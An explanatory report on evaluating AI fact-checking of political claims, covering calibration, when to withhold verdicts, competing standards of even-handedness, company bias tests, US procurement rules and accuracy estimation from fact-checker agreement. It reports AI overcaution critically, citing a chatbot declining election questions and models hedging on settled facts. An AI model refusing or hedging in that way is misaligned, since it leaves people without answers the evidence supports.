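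*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports one of the few results for political claims. To test their measure of misleading content, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini score 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The average score rose from 0.66 for claims rated True to 0.76 for Mostly True, 0.87 for Mostly False and 0.92 for False. But anyone who read the scores as probabilities would conclude that even the True claims were probably misleading. A developer could correct this by measuring how often claims with a given score turn out to be false, although the correction would depend on PolitiFact's thresholds and choice of claims.

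Errors in the reference verdicts can distort measurements of calibration as well as accuracy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an answer key that listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. The model correctly answered eight, but when the key is wrong, a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence. Correcting a few such cases raised one model's measured accuracy by four percentage points and another's by three, and their calibration looked substantially better. Researchers can't correct the grade for an exaggerated forecast in the same way, because there is no record of the right grade to look up.

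None of these studies measured calibration specifically on political claims that professional fact-checkers disagree about, and no other published study appears to have done so. Such a study would need several independent verdicts on each claim and separate judgments about which facts the evidence settles.

### Asking the same question again

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly. *Beyond Verdicts* ran each claim three times and recorded the share of runs that produced each verdict. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) had a model judge 500 claims five times each. The model's verdicts were very consistent on claims the researchers classed as known to it, and more varied on the others.

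Ten runs of a model may not be a good substitute for a panel of ten fact-checkers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models of the time each answered 500 legal questions 20 times. The models changed their answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions, but only 24 questions were unstable for all three, compared with about 12 expected by chance. If the instability had mostly come from the difficulty of the law, the unstable questions should have overlapped much more. Variation between runs mainly reflected each model's own uncertainty, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will also look certain.

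Full Fact's AI benchmark puts the same questions to leading models every day, and Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty.

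Models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Full Fact also found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases.

An answer that leaves out where a rule applies is overconfident even without a percentage, so the benchmark detects a kind of error that a numerical test would miss. But it does not measure calibration in the statistical sense, because none of its five criteria compares a model's stated confidence with how often the model is right. The ODI, a British institute that tested chatbots on questions about public services, also found high levels of inconsistency and called for openness about uncertainty.

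### When to withhold a verdict

A system that withholds its doubtful verdicts will make fewer mistakes but help fewer people. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) treats fact-checking as this kind of trade-off. A developer can turn it into a rule by deciding how bad a wrong verdict is compared with no verdict. Let W be the cost of a wrong verdict and A the cost of withholding one. A calibrated system with confidence p should answer if:

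p > 1 − A / W

If a wrong verdict is five times as bad as no verdict, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. The threshold drops to 50% if a wrong verdict is only twice as bad.

A well-calibrated system that is 95% confident about 60 claims and 60% confident about 40 others will get about 19 verdicts wrong if it answers all 100. If it answers only the first 60, it will get about three wrong and leave 40 users without a verdict. Counting each missing verdict as one unit of harm, withholding the 40 reduces the total harm from 95 to 55 if a wrong verdict is five times as harmful as none. If a wrong verdict is only twice as harmful, withholding them raises the total from 38 to 46.

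The confidence in this rule has to be the probability that the finding is right. If the system used the share of fact-checkers who favour a grade, it would withhold its verdict in the example of ten fact-checkers at any cut-off above 60%, even if all ten agreed on the facts. A simple policy for disputed claims follows:

- If the evidence supports a finding strongly enough, state it, even if fact-checkers would grade the claim differently.
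- If only the grade is in doubt, give the range of likely grades.
- If the finding itself is too uncertain, withhold the verdict and say what evidence is missing.

Current models may not follow such a policy just because a prompt asks them to. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' confidence remained as well calibrated as before, but they still answered when they should have withheld an answer. Developers may therefore need to apply the cut-off outside the model. Confidence in an answer of "not enough information" needs separate testing, because the two models in *Veri-R1* (2025) became less accurate on that label as their confidence rose.

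Companies sometimes withhold answers by topic instead. In the two weeks before the 2024 British general election, Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about it while ChatGPT-4o generally answered, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Such a policy avoids some errors but also denies people answers that the evidence clearly supports.

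### Hedging on settled facts

Too much caution can mislead as badly as too little. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 99% likely to be true, but a system reports 60%. Its expected Brier score is worse by (0.60 − 0.99)², or about 0.15, than if it had reported 99%. The penalty is the same for a system that reports 99% when the evidence supports only 60%.

Words can have the same effect as numbers. If a chatbot said "people disagree about whether Congress raised its own pay", the sentence would be true, but a reader would reasonably think the facts about members' salaries were unclear.

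Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, penalise both "false certainty" and "false uncertainty". They gave three AI models passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then removed the evidence, made it vague or added a contradictory passage. In the German test, the average score was 97% with clear evidence, 86% with none, 85% with vague evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. The scores also cover accuracy and impartiality, but the models had the most trouble matching the certainty of their answers to the evidence. A panel of three smaller AI models did the scoring, and the questions were about what parties stand for, so the results are only indirect evidence about fact-checking.

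### The case for a single clear verdict

Most people who ask whether a claim is true want an answer, and a list of grades with percentages can feel like an evasion. Lenz designed *Beyond Benchmarks* without an option to abstain, partly because a user who gets no verdict still has no result. Platforms also need a single decision on whether to label a post.

Developers are easier to hold accountable when their systems give clear verdicts. If a system rates a claim "False" and the claim turns out to be true, everyone can see the error. A single case can't disprove an estimate that 60% of fact-checkers would choose "Mostly False", so a developer could use such estimates to avoid criticism.

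These are further reasons for a verdict to start with its conclusion. If a platform also requires a single grade, the system can choose the one it expects most fact-checkers to give, which is Mostly False in the example of ten. It should then mention the disagreement only if another grade is a serious possibility.

For any new claim, the system also has to guess the verdict distribution, since no panel of fact-checkers will have rated it. Until a developer has tested such guesses against real panels, the system should leave out the percentages and describe how a stricter or more lenient fact-checker might see the claim.

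## What political even-handedness requires of a verdict

A system can report its confidence honestly and still judge one political side more strictly than the other. Few people would defend this, but people disagree about how to detect it. A critic of PolitiFact may count how often each party gets a "false" verdict, while an engineer may compare the error rates for each party's claims. A system that passes one of these tests will often fail the other.

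### Four standards that conflict

"Even-handed" could mean any of four things:

- **Equal shares:** The system calls the same percentage of each side's claims false.
- **Equal error rates:** It catches the same percentage of each side's false claims, and wrongly flags the same percentage of each side's true ones.
- **Equal reliability:** When it calls a claim false, it is right equally often for both sides.
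- **Equal treatment of mirrored claims:** It gives the same verdict to two claims that are alike in form and in strength of evidence but favour opposite sides.

Suppose 30% of Side A's claims and 15% of Side B's are false. For both sides, a system flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones as false.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 300 | 150 |
| False claims flagged | 240 | 120 |
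| True claims flagged | 70 | 85 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 31% | 20.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 59% |

The error rates are equal, but the other two percentages differ, and both sides have something to complain about. Side A gets about 50% more flags than Side B. Side B is more truthful, yet a larger number of its true claims are wrongly flagged, and 41% of the flags against it are mistakes.

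Different numbers would give the same kind of result. The odds that a flag is right are:

odds that a flag is right = odds that a claim is false × (share of false claims flagged / share of true claims flagged)

With equal error rates, the ratio in brackets is the same for both sides (here it is 8), so the odds that a flag is right must differ whenever a larger share of one side's claims is false. The only exception is a system that never flags a true claim, because its flags are always right. Even that system would flag a larger share of Side A's claims.

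A developer could make the other measures equal, but only by treating the sides differently. To lower the share of Side A's claims that are flagged to 20.5%, matching Side B's, without changing how often true claims are wrongly flagged, the system would have to catch only 45% of Side A's false claims, against 80% of Side B's. For 77% of flags to be correct on each side, it could wrongly flag only about 4% of Side B's true claims, against 10% of Side A's.

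Equal treatment of mirrored claims doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Suppose a system catches 90% of blatant falsehoods and 50% of subtle ones, whichever side they come from. If three quarters of Side A's falsehoods are blatant but only a quarter of Side B's are, the system will catch 80% of Side A's falsehoods and 60% of Side B's.

### Which standard suits a verdict

Someone who asks whether a claim is true wants to know about that claim. The system should therefore follow the fourth standard and give the answer it would give if the same evidence helped the other side. Equal shares is the worst of the four standards, because it requires a double standard whenever the parties differ in truthfulness. Equal error rates are a useful check across many verdicts if the two sides' claims are about equally hard to judge. A gap in reliability is a reason to tell users how strong the evidence is.

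The fourth standard also has a drawback. Suppose the system finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if a claim is false as if it is true. If the system also considered how often each side's claims are false, it would put the chance of falsehood at 56% for a claim from Side A and 35% for one from Side B. Both numbers are calibrated, but the system would call Side A's claim "probably false" and Side B's "probably true" on identical evidence.

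A forecaster predicting whether a claim is true would use the speaker's party, because it carries information, but a fact-checker has good reason not to, since an honest politician would be judged more harshly for their colleagues' record. How often each party's politicians make false claims is also disputed, so a system that relied on those rates would build one answer to the dispute into every verdict.

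### Who gets rated inaccurate

In the United States, the two sides' ratings differ. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend users who seemed to favour Trump, but those users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true whether politically balanced or all-Republican groups of laypeople judged the sites. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

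In announcing the study, the Oxford Internet Institute presents the higher number of suspensions as no evidence of biased policies. That is right, but the study doesn't show that the policies were unbiased either, since a real difference in behaviour and a biased policy could coexist. The quality of a news site is also only a rough guide to whether a particular article is accurate.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) got closer to individual claims by using Community Notes. They examined 218,382 English-language notes that called a post misleading, written between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts they followed. X rated 19,569 of these notes helpful, which requires agreement between raters who usually disagree. Of the helpful notes, 13,658 were on posts by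 Republicans and 5,911 on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.1 when the researchers used only one method to infer a poster's politics.

The 2.3 ratio is the product of two smaller ratios. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful (10.4% against 6.8%). The gap was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 81.9% of the posts with helpful notes, and narrowest on the economy, where they wrote 63.7%.

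Democrats wrote more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the". But the sample included posts on every subject, so it doesn't show how many checkable claims each side made.

AI systems show the same pattern, as Renault and colleagues found in their later study of Grok and Perplexity.

### A real difference, or a shared bias?

The simplest explanation is that American conservatives on social media shared more inaccurate material in these years. It accounts for the agreement between professionals, laypeople and AI systems without assuming that they all make the same mistake.

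Fact-checkers, Community Notes and AI systems may instead all make the same mistake because they rely on the same sources. If journalists, academics and official bodies share liberal assumptions, their publications will shape what fact-checkers conclude, what Community Notes link to and what AI systems learn. The AI results add the least independent evidence, since Grok and Perplexity can read both fact-checks and notes.

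Politically balanced raters make it hard to believe one version of this explanation, that Democrats mark down conservative posts unchecked. Renault and colleagues point out that if too many contributors were Democrats, the requirement for cross-party agreement should have reduced the imbalance. Instead, the share of notes on Republicans' posts rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of those rated helpful.

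That rise is less conclusive than it looks, because contributors can write weak notes. They proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached helpful status. If many of them wrote poor notes about Democrats out of irritation, the success rate of notes on Democrats' posts would fall even if those posts were no more accurate. The total number of helpful notes avoids this problem because it doesn't include weak notes.

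Balanced raters also can't correct for posts that nobody wrote a good note about, so uneven selection can still affect the totals. They can't correct for an assumption that both groups share, either. Requiring agreement also removes some of the cases people argue about most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the system acts too rarely on polarising posts. If one side's falsehoods are more polarising, the count of helpful notes will understate them, which could widen or narrow the measured gap.

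Most of the gap on social media is probably real, although its size is uncertain. The evidence is about users' posts and links, so we can infer much less from it about politicians' statements.

A test of equal error rates would also fail to detect a shared bias. Suppose 15% of each side's claims are false, but the reference verdicts wrongly mark another 15% of Side A's claims as false. A system that copied the reference verdicts would appear to make no errors on either side, but it would have wrongly flagged 15 of every 85 true claims from Side A, or about 18%. A test with mirrored claims can reveal such a bias because it requires only a judgement that two claims have equally good support.

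### How to build mirrored claims

The easiest test for even-handedness is to keep the claim and change the speaker's party. Both versions have the same evidence, so any consistent difference in the verdicts comes from the party label. But this test can't reveal whether the system is stricter about claims that help one side, such as claims about the benefits of tax cuts.

A researcher can also invent the evidence, giving the system a file about a fictional state in which one party's governor overstated job growth by 20%, and then the same file with the parties swapped. This mirrors the content exactly too, but it tests only how the system weighs evidence it is given. The test could miss a bias in which sources the system searches for or in what it learned during training.

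Real claims are the hardest to pair. The Ohio healthcare ad used a figure about 61% of the way up KFF's range and left out the word "projected". A mirror might be an invented Republican ad which says that the same law "gave 490,000 Ohioans a tax cut", with an independent estimate of 350,000 to 580,000, so that both figures fall at the same point in their ranges. But a tax cut may arrive automatically, while insurance losses depend on what people do after the law changes, so the tax-cut forecast is safer. "Gave" is also milder than "kick". A system that graded the two ads differently might be biased, or it might be responding to these differences.

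Many political claims have no equivalent from the other side. If one party's leader denies losing an election and the other party's doesn't, a researcher would have to compare the denial with a weaker claim from the other party. A fair system would then look biased because it judged the two claims differently.

One remedy is to have people from both parties judge how strong the evidence is before they see any verdict, and keep only the pairs both groups consider equal. This would make the test more credible but also remove many of the disputes that matter most.

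The direction of the mismatches matters more than their number, because AI systems are somewhat inconsistent anyway. Suppose a system gives different verdicts on 30 of 200 pairs. If 15 mismatches favour each side, there is no sign of bias. A split of 22 to 8, or one more uneven, would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions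 as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models did well on neutral questions. Strongly charged liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could show signs of bias.

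Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to a test with mirrored claims. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for the Democratic approach to healthcare and another to argue for the Republican approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
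|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic considers the top four about equal. The comparison with GPT-5 may be somewhat unfair, since the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 did not.

Neither test measures whether factual verdicts are even-handed. OpenAI's test left out web search, which chatbots use to find evidence on new claims. Anthropic's main measure could penalize an accurate answer. If one request asks for evidence that Congress raised its own pay in 2022 and another asks for evidence that it did not, a truthful model's answers should be unequal, because only one claim has strong evidence behind it. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but none of the test's three measures covers it.

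### The limits of self-testing

In both tests, the company chose the definition of bias, the questions and the AI judge. A company that trains a model to meet its own definition can expect a good score, and users who reject that definition will learn little from the score. Wilde and colleagues argue that AI developers are poorly placed to evaluate their own systems, although their employer, Forum AI, offers evaluations itself.

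Anthropic took some steps against this problem. It published its questions and its instructions to the judge, and it reported scores for two competitors that were slightly above its own. It also tried other judges, and found that Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

However, AI judges may agree partly because they share blind spots, and the judges sometimes applied the standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The judges' results differed most for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on the choice of judge.

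### Asking people on both sides

Harrison (2025) reports on independent research that used human judges, in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Agreement across parties makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan irritation, but it concerns how people perceived the answers, not whether the answers were accurate.

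Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ran a much larger test. They took 200 questions on 20 disputed issues from Reddit and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one that gave each side a short paragraph. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them.

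Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer as the one with the highest approval that is equal on both sides. The approval must be high as well as equal because an answer that everyone hates also gets equal approval. The two-paragraph answer came closest to this standard most often. Its approval differed between the sides by less than five percentage points on average, and people liked it almost as much as an answer that took their own side. Default answers from every model except Grok got more approval from liberals on average, although the lean varied by issue.

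They also criticise the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque, which seems unfair to Anthropic, since anyone can rerun its test.

Balanced approval makes sense for questions about values, which the researchers deliberately chose. For example, they asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. But equal approval would be a poor standard for a verdict. An accurate "false" will often please one side more than the other, and aiming for equal approval could lead a system to soften it.

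### Fisher's eight approximations

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no system can be fully neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and staying silent favours whichever side is stronger. Training data and human feedback also carry people's biases into a model. Because a model's answers vary, even one that is neutral on average can give a biased answer.

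They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. They developed these for political questions in general, but applying them to the claim about Congress's pay raise shows how differently they work for verdicts:

| Approximation | What it could mean for the pay-raise claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | The user gets no help with a settled question |
| Avoidance | It explains how Congress sets salaries but gives no verdict | The user may take the answer as a hint |
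| Reasonable pluralism | It presents the view that Congress got a raise and the view that it didn't | A false claim looks respectable |
| Output transparency | It gives a verdict and labels any lean in it | The label doesn't remove the lean |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the same verdict whoever asks and whichever party is in power | It can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | It adopts the user's own lean | Two users get different facts |
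| System transparency | The developer publishes tests of the system's lean | Users may be swayed anyway |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users compare systems with different leans | They have to work out which one is right |

Uniform neutrality comes closest to treating mirrored claims equally, and it fits a verdict best. Pluralism suits the question of whether Congress deserves more money. Fisher and colleagues recognise the risk of "both-sidesism". They note that information quality may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that always balances them may have to include worse information.

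Their test suggests that models don't always separate the two kinds of question. They thought that questions about voting, such as how to register, and questions about universal human rights both needed a plain answer. GPT-4o gave one to 88.6% of the voting questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of the human rights questions. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o did the sorting, which matched human judgement only 75% of the time in a small check.

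The argument that political neutrality is impossible is strong for questions about values. It is weaker for verdicts, because a fact-checker who applies one standard of evidence can reach a conclusion that helps one side and still be even-handed. Fact-checkers must still make some choices, such as how much an omission should lower a grade, and a rule may not be neutral even if a system applies it equally to both sides.

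### Chatbots with a political lean

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested fact-checking systems that openly take a side, in two experiments with 705 Americans. They built two chatbots from GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning sites and principles. Both also had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible.

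Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed each headline with one of two chatbots, and then rated it again. Everyone used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

| Bot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
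| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People mostly followed the bot's verdict, even when they didn't share its politics. In the first experiment, the bot's political lean made a small difference when it correctly confirmed a headline that, like the bot, was far from the participant's politics. The bot's lean made no detectable difference to how much people lowered their trust in false headlines.

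This is encouraging for corrections, but developers also can't rely on users to resist a slanted system. A wrong "false" verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict increased it. Such mistakes were not rare. The left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning bot 80% to 86%.

Those figures probably overstate both bots' accuracy, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the bots could search for the published verdicts. The right-leaning bot's lower accuracy may come from its sources, its instructions or both, so it doesn't measure how accurate conservatives are.

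When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This is a problem for neutrality through diversity, which works best when people compare systems rather than settle on the one that suits them.

He and colleagues used 33 headlines from each combination of true or false and left or right. With a balanced set, equal error rates would also produce equal shares and equal reliability, so all three standards could hold at once. They would no longer all hold if the same system judged real claims and one side's claims were false more often. A developer who reports equal results from a balanced test should therefore say that users may still see unequal shares.

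### What the US government requires

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

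Neither principle requires a model to call equal shares of each party's claims false. If one party makes more false claims, a truthful model will call more of its claims false. The neutrality principle is partly about intention, so if training data made a model stricter with one side, its developers might not have broken the rule on their conduct, even though the model's verdicts would be uneven.

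The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which makes its own neutrality easy to question. Vought (2025), the White House budget director, left that example out when he restated the principle in the detailed rules, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued in December 2025.

Those rules required agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. Sellers must provide basic documents, such as a description of the model and a policy on acceptable use. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, for which Vought gives the example of pairs of prompts on political topics, but the rules set no pass mark. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the budget office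 extends them.

Agencies have been putting the principles into practice during 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for its own purchases. By August the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had drafted and revised a standard contract clause. Companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency made some changes and issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Four days later the Pentagon's guidance for its own AI purchases became public (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

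These rules cover what the government buys, not the chatbots that voters use, though companies may sell similar models to both. Besides an overall bias score, an agency that wanted to know about factual verdicts could ask a seller for the error rates on each side's true and false claims, the verdicts on mirrored claims, and the names of whoever decided that the claims in each pair had equally good evidence.

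## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To calculate an AI system's error rate, researchers have to know which of its verdicts are wrong. For disputed political claims, they usually have only the verdicts of several fact-checkers, who also make mistakes. Statistical methods can still estimate the highest score a system could get, whether it does as well as an additional fact-checker would, and roughly how often it is right. The accuracy estimates depend on fact-checkers making their mistakes independently, which is often doubtful.

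### The highest score a perfect judge could get

When the fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues rated political articles, their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.56. If an AI judge rated every article correctly, its ratings would still not correlate perfectly with any of these fact-checkers' ratings, because it would not reproduce their mistakes.

The standard model splits each rating into two parts:

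rating = true score + error

Assume that the fact-checkers are equally noisy, and that their errors are unrelated to the true scores and to one another. The correlation between two fact-checkers then equals the share of the variation in their ratings that comes from the true scores, which is 56% here. A perfect judge's correlation with one fact-checker is the square root of that share:

√0.56 ≈ 0.75

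*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) credits this rule to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Under the rule, a system that correlates with a fact-checker at 0.70 is much more accurate than it appears. If a system reached 0.85 on a large sample, it would probably be reproducing some of that fact-checker's errors, for instance because it had found the published verdicts.

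The result changes if the assumptions are wrong. If one fact-checker is more careful than the other, a perfect judge might correlate at 0.80 with the careful one and 0.70 with the other, since 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56.

Errors that fact-checkers share are a bigger problem, because the "true score" in this model is the average rating that a large population of similar raters would give, which may differ from the ground truth. Suppose a quarter of the variation the fact-checkers share comes from a common bias unrelated to the truth. A judge that follows the ground truth will then correlate with a fact-checker at only √0.42, or 0.65, while a judge with the same bias can still reach 0.75.

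Averaging the ratings of several fact-checkers raises the ceiling on how well a judge can correlate with them. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives one ceiling for a perfect judge and another for a judge as error-prone as a single human. By the same reasoning, if three fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.56, a perfect judge would correlate with their average at 0.89, and another fact-checker would correlate with it at 0.67. A system that reached 0.70 would therefore beat a typical fact-checker but still have a lot of room to improve.

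Uto also shows that agreement between two humans understates what a perfect judge could achieve. In his noisiest simulation, two raters agreed with each other at 0.48 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, while the true scores agreed with the raters' average at 0.80.

In fact-checking archives, however, some claims have two verdicts and others have five. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) adapts the ceiling to uneven numbers of raters and uneven disagreement. It estimates how much of the variation in the average ratings is noise, subtracts that, and takes the square root of the share that remains. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

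Cumlin's example is a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings overall, against a ceiling of 0.95, but only 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. Noise in the listeners' ratings explains part of that drop, and the program's errors explain the rest. Researchers could calculate separate ceilings for different political topics in the same way.

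A ceiling estimated from one set of claims may not apply to another. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a common reliability statistic for an AI model's grades on 180 short answers and for error-free grades on the same answers. Both came to 0.52. In simulations with a fixed grading error rate of about 5%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The figure of 0.56 between fact-checkers likewise depends partly on which articles Facebook's software picked.

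### Does the AI do as well as another fact-checker?

A more practical question is whether an AI system agrees with each expert as well as the other experts do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a formal test. With three fact-checkers, A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Leave out A. For each claim, compare how well the AI's verdict matches those of B and C with how well A's does.
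2. Count the claims on which the AI does at least as well as A, and those on which A does at least as well as the AI.
3. Test whether A's lead, if any, is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. If it is, the AI "wins" against A.
4. Repeat for B and C, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the fact-checkers.

Suppose that on 100 claims, the AI matches B and C better than A does on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The AI is then at least as good as A on 80 claims, and A is at least as good as the AI on 85. When the human judges are experts, Calderon and colleagues allow the AI a margin of 20 percentage points because its verdicts are so much cheaper. A's lead of five points is well within that margin, so the AI wins despite doing slightly worse. That margin seems too generous for verdicts that could damage a politician's reputation.

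The test needs at least three people and often only 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried it on six AI models and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. They warn that someone could make an AI system pass by comparing it with weak annotators, so researchers should report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same fact-checkers rate many of the same claims, which is rarely met outside experiments. The test repeatedly draws three human verdicts on each claim, replaces one with the AI's, and compares agreement with and without the AI. The AI passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel's chance-corrected agreement is 0.38, its disagreement is 0.62, so agreement with the AI included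 must stay above about 0.32.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Of the model-dataset combinations, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% passed with the best prompt for each model. Whether a combination passed depended mostly on the task. Neither this study nor the earlier one included political fact-checks.

One of the 20 datasets, a set of photographs, also has an answer key. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So passing can be a good sign of accuracy when people are mostly right, as they were on 94% of these photographs.

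Passing the test is weaker evidence when the human raters agree little or fall into camps. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if the raters' chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.2, because even random answers can pass when agreement is below about 0.1. In their simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, an AI that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

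On a dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed the test when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A developer could run the same test separately with left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers if each claim had at least three verdicts from each side.

Passing also doesn't show that a system finds the truth better than the experts do. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as true and false, a judge that always predicts the majority verdict gets a perfect score on their measure. A system that corrects the majority's mistakes would score lower.

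### From agreement to accuracy

Renault and colleagues made an informal version of this comparison. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of its verdicts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. The two percentages are close, but they don't measure how often Grok-3 or the fact-checkers were right.

With some strong assumptions, a short calculation gives an answer. Let each claim be either true or false, and let every fact-checker be right with the same probability, p. If their errors are independent, two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

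p² + (1 − p)² = 0.593

This gives p ≈ 0.72, so each fact-checker is right about 72% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, 0.28, so we also have to assume that fact-checkers are right more often than not.) If the AI is right with probability a, and its errors are independent of theirs, then:

0.72a + 0.28(1 − a) = 0.579

The solution is a ≈ 0.68. A difference of 1.4 percentage points in agreement therefore becomes a difference of about three points in accuracy.

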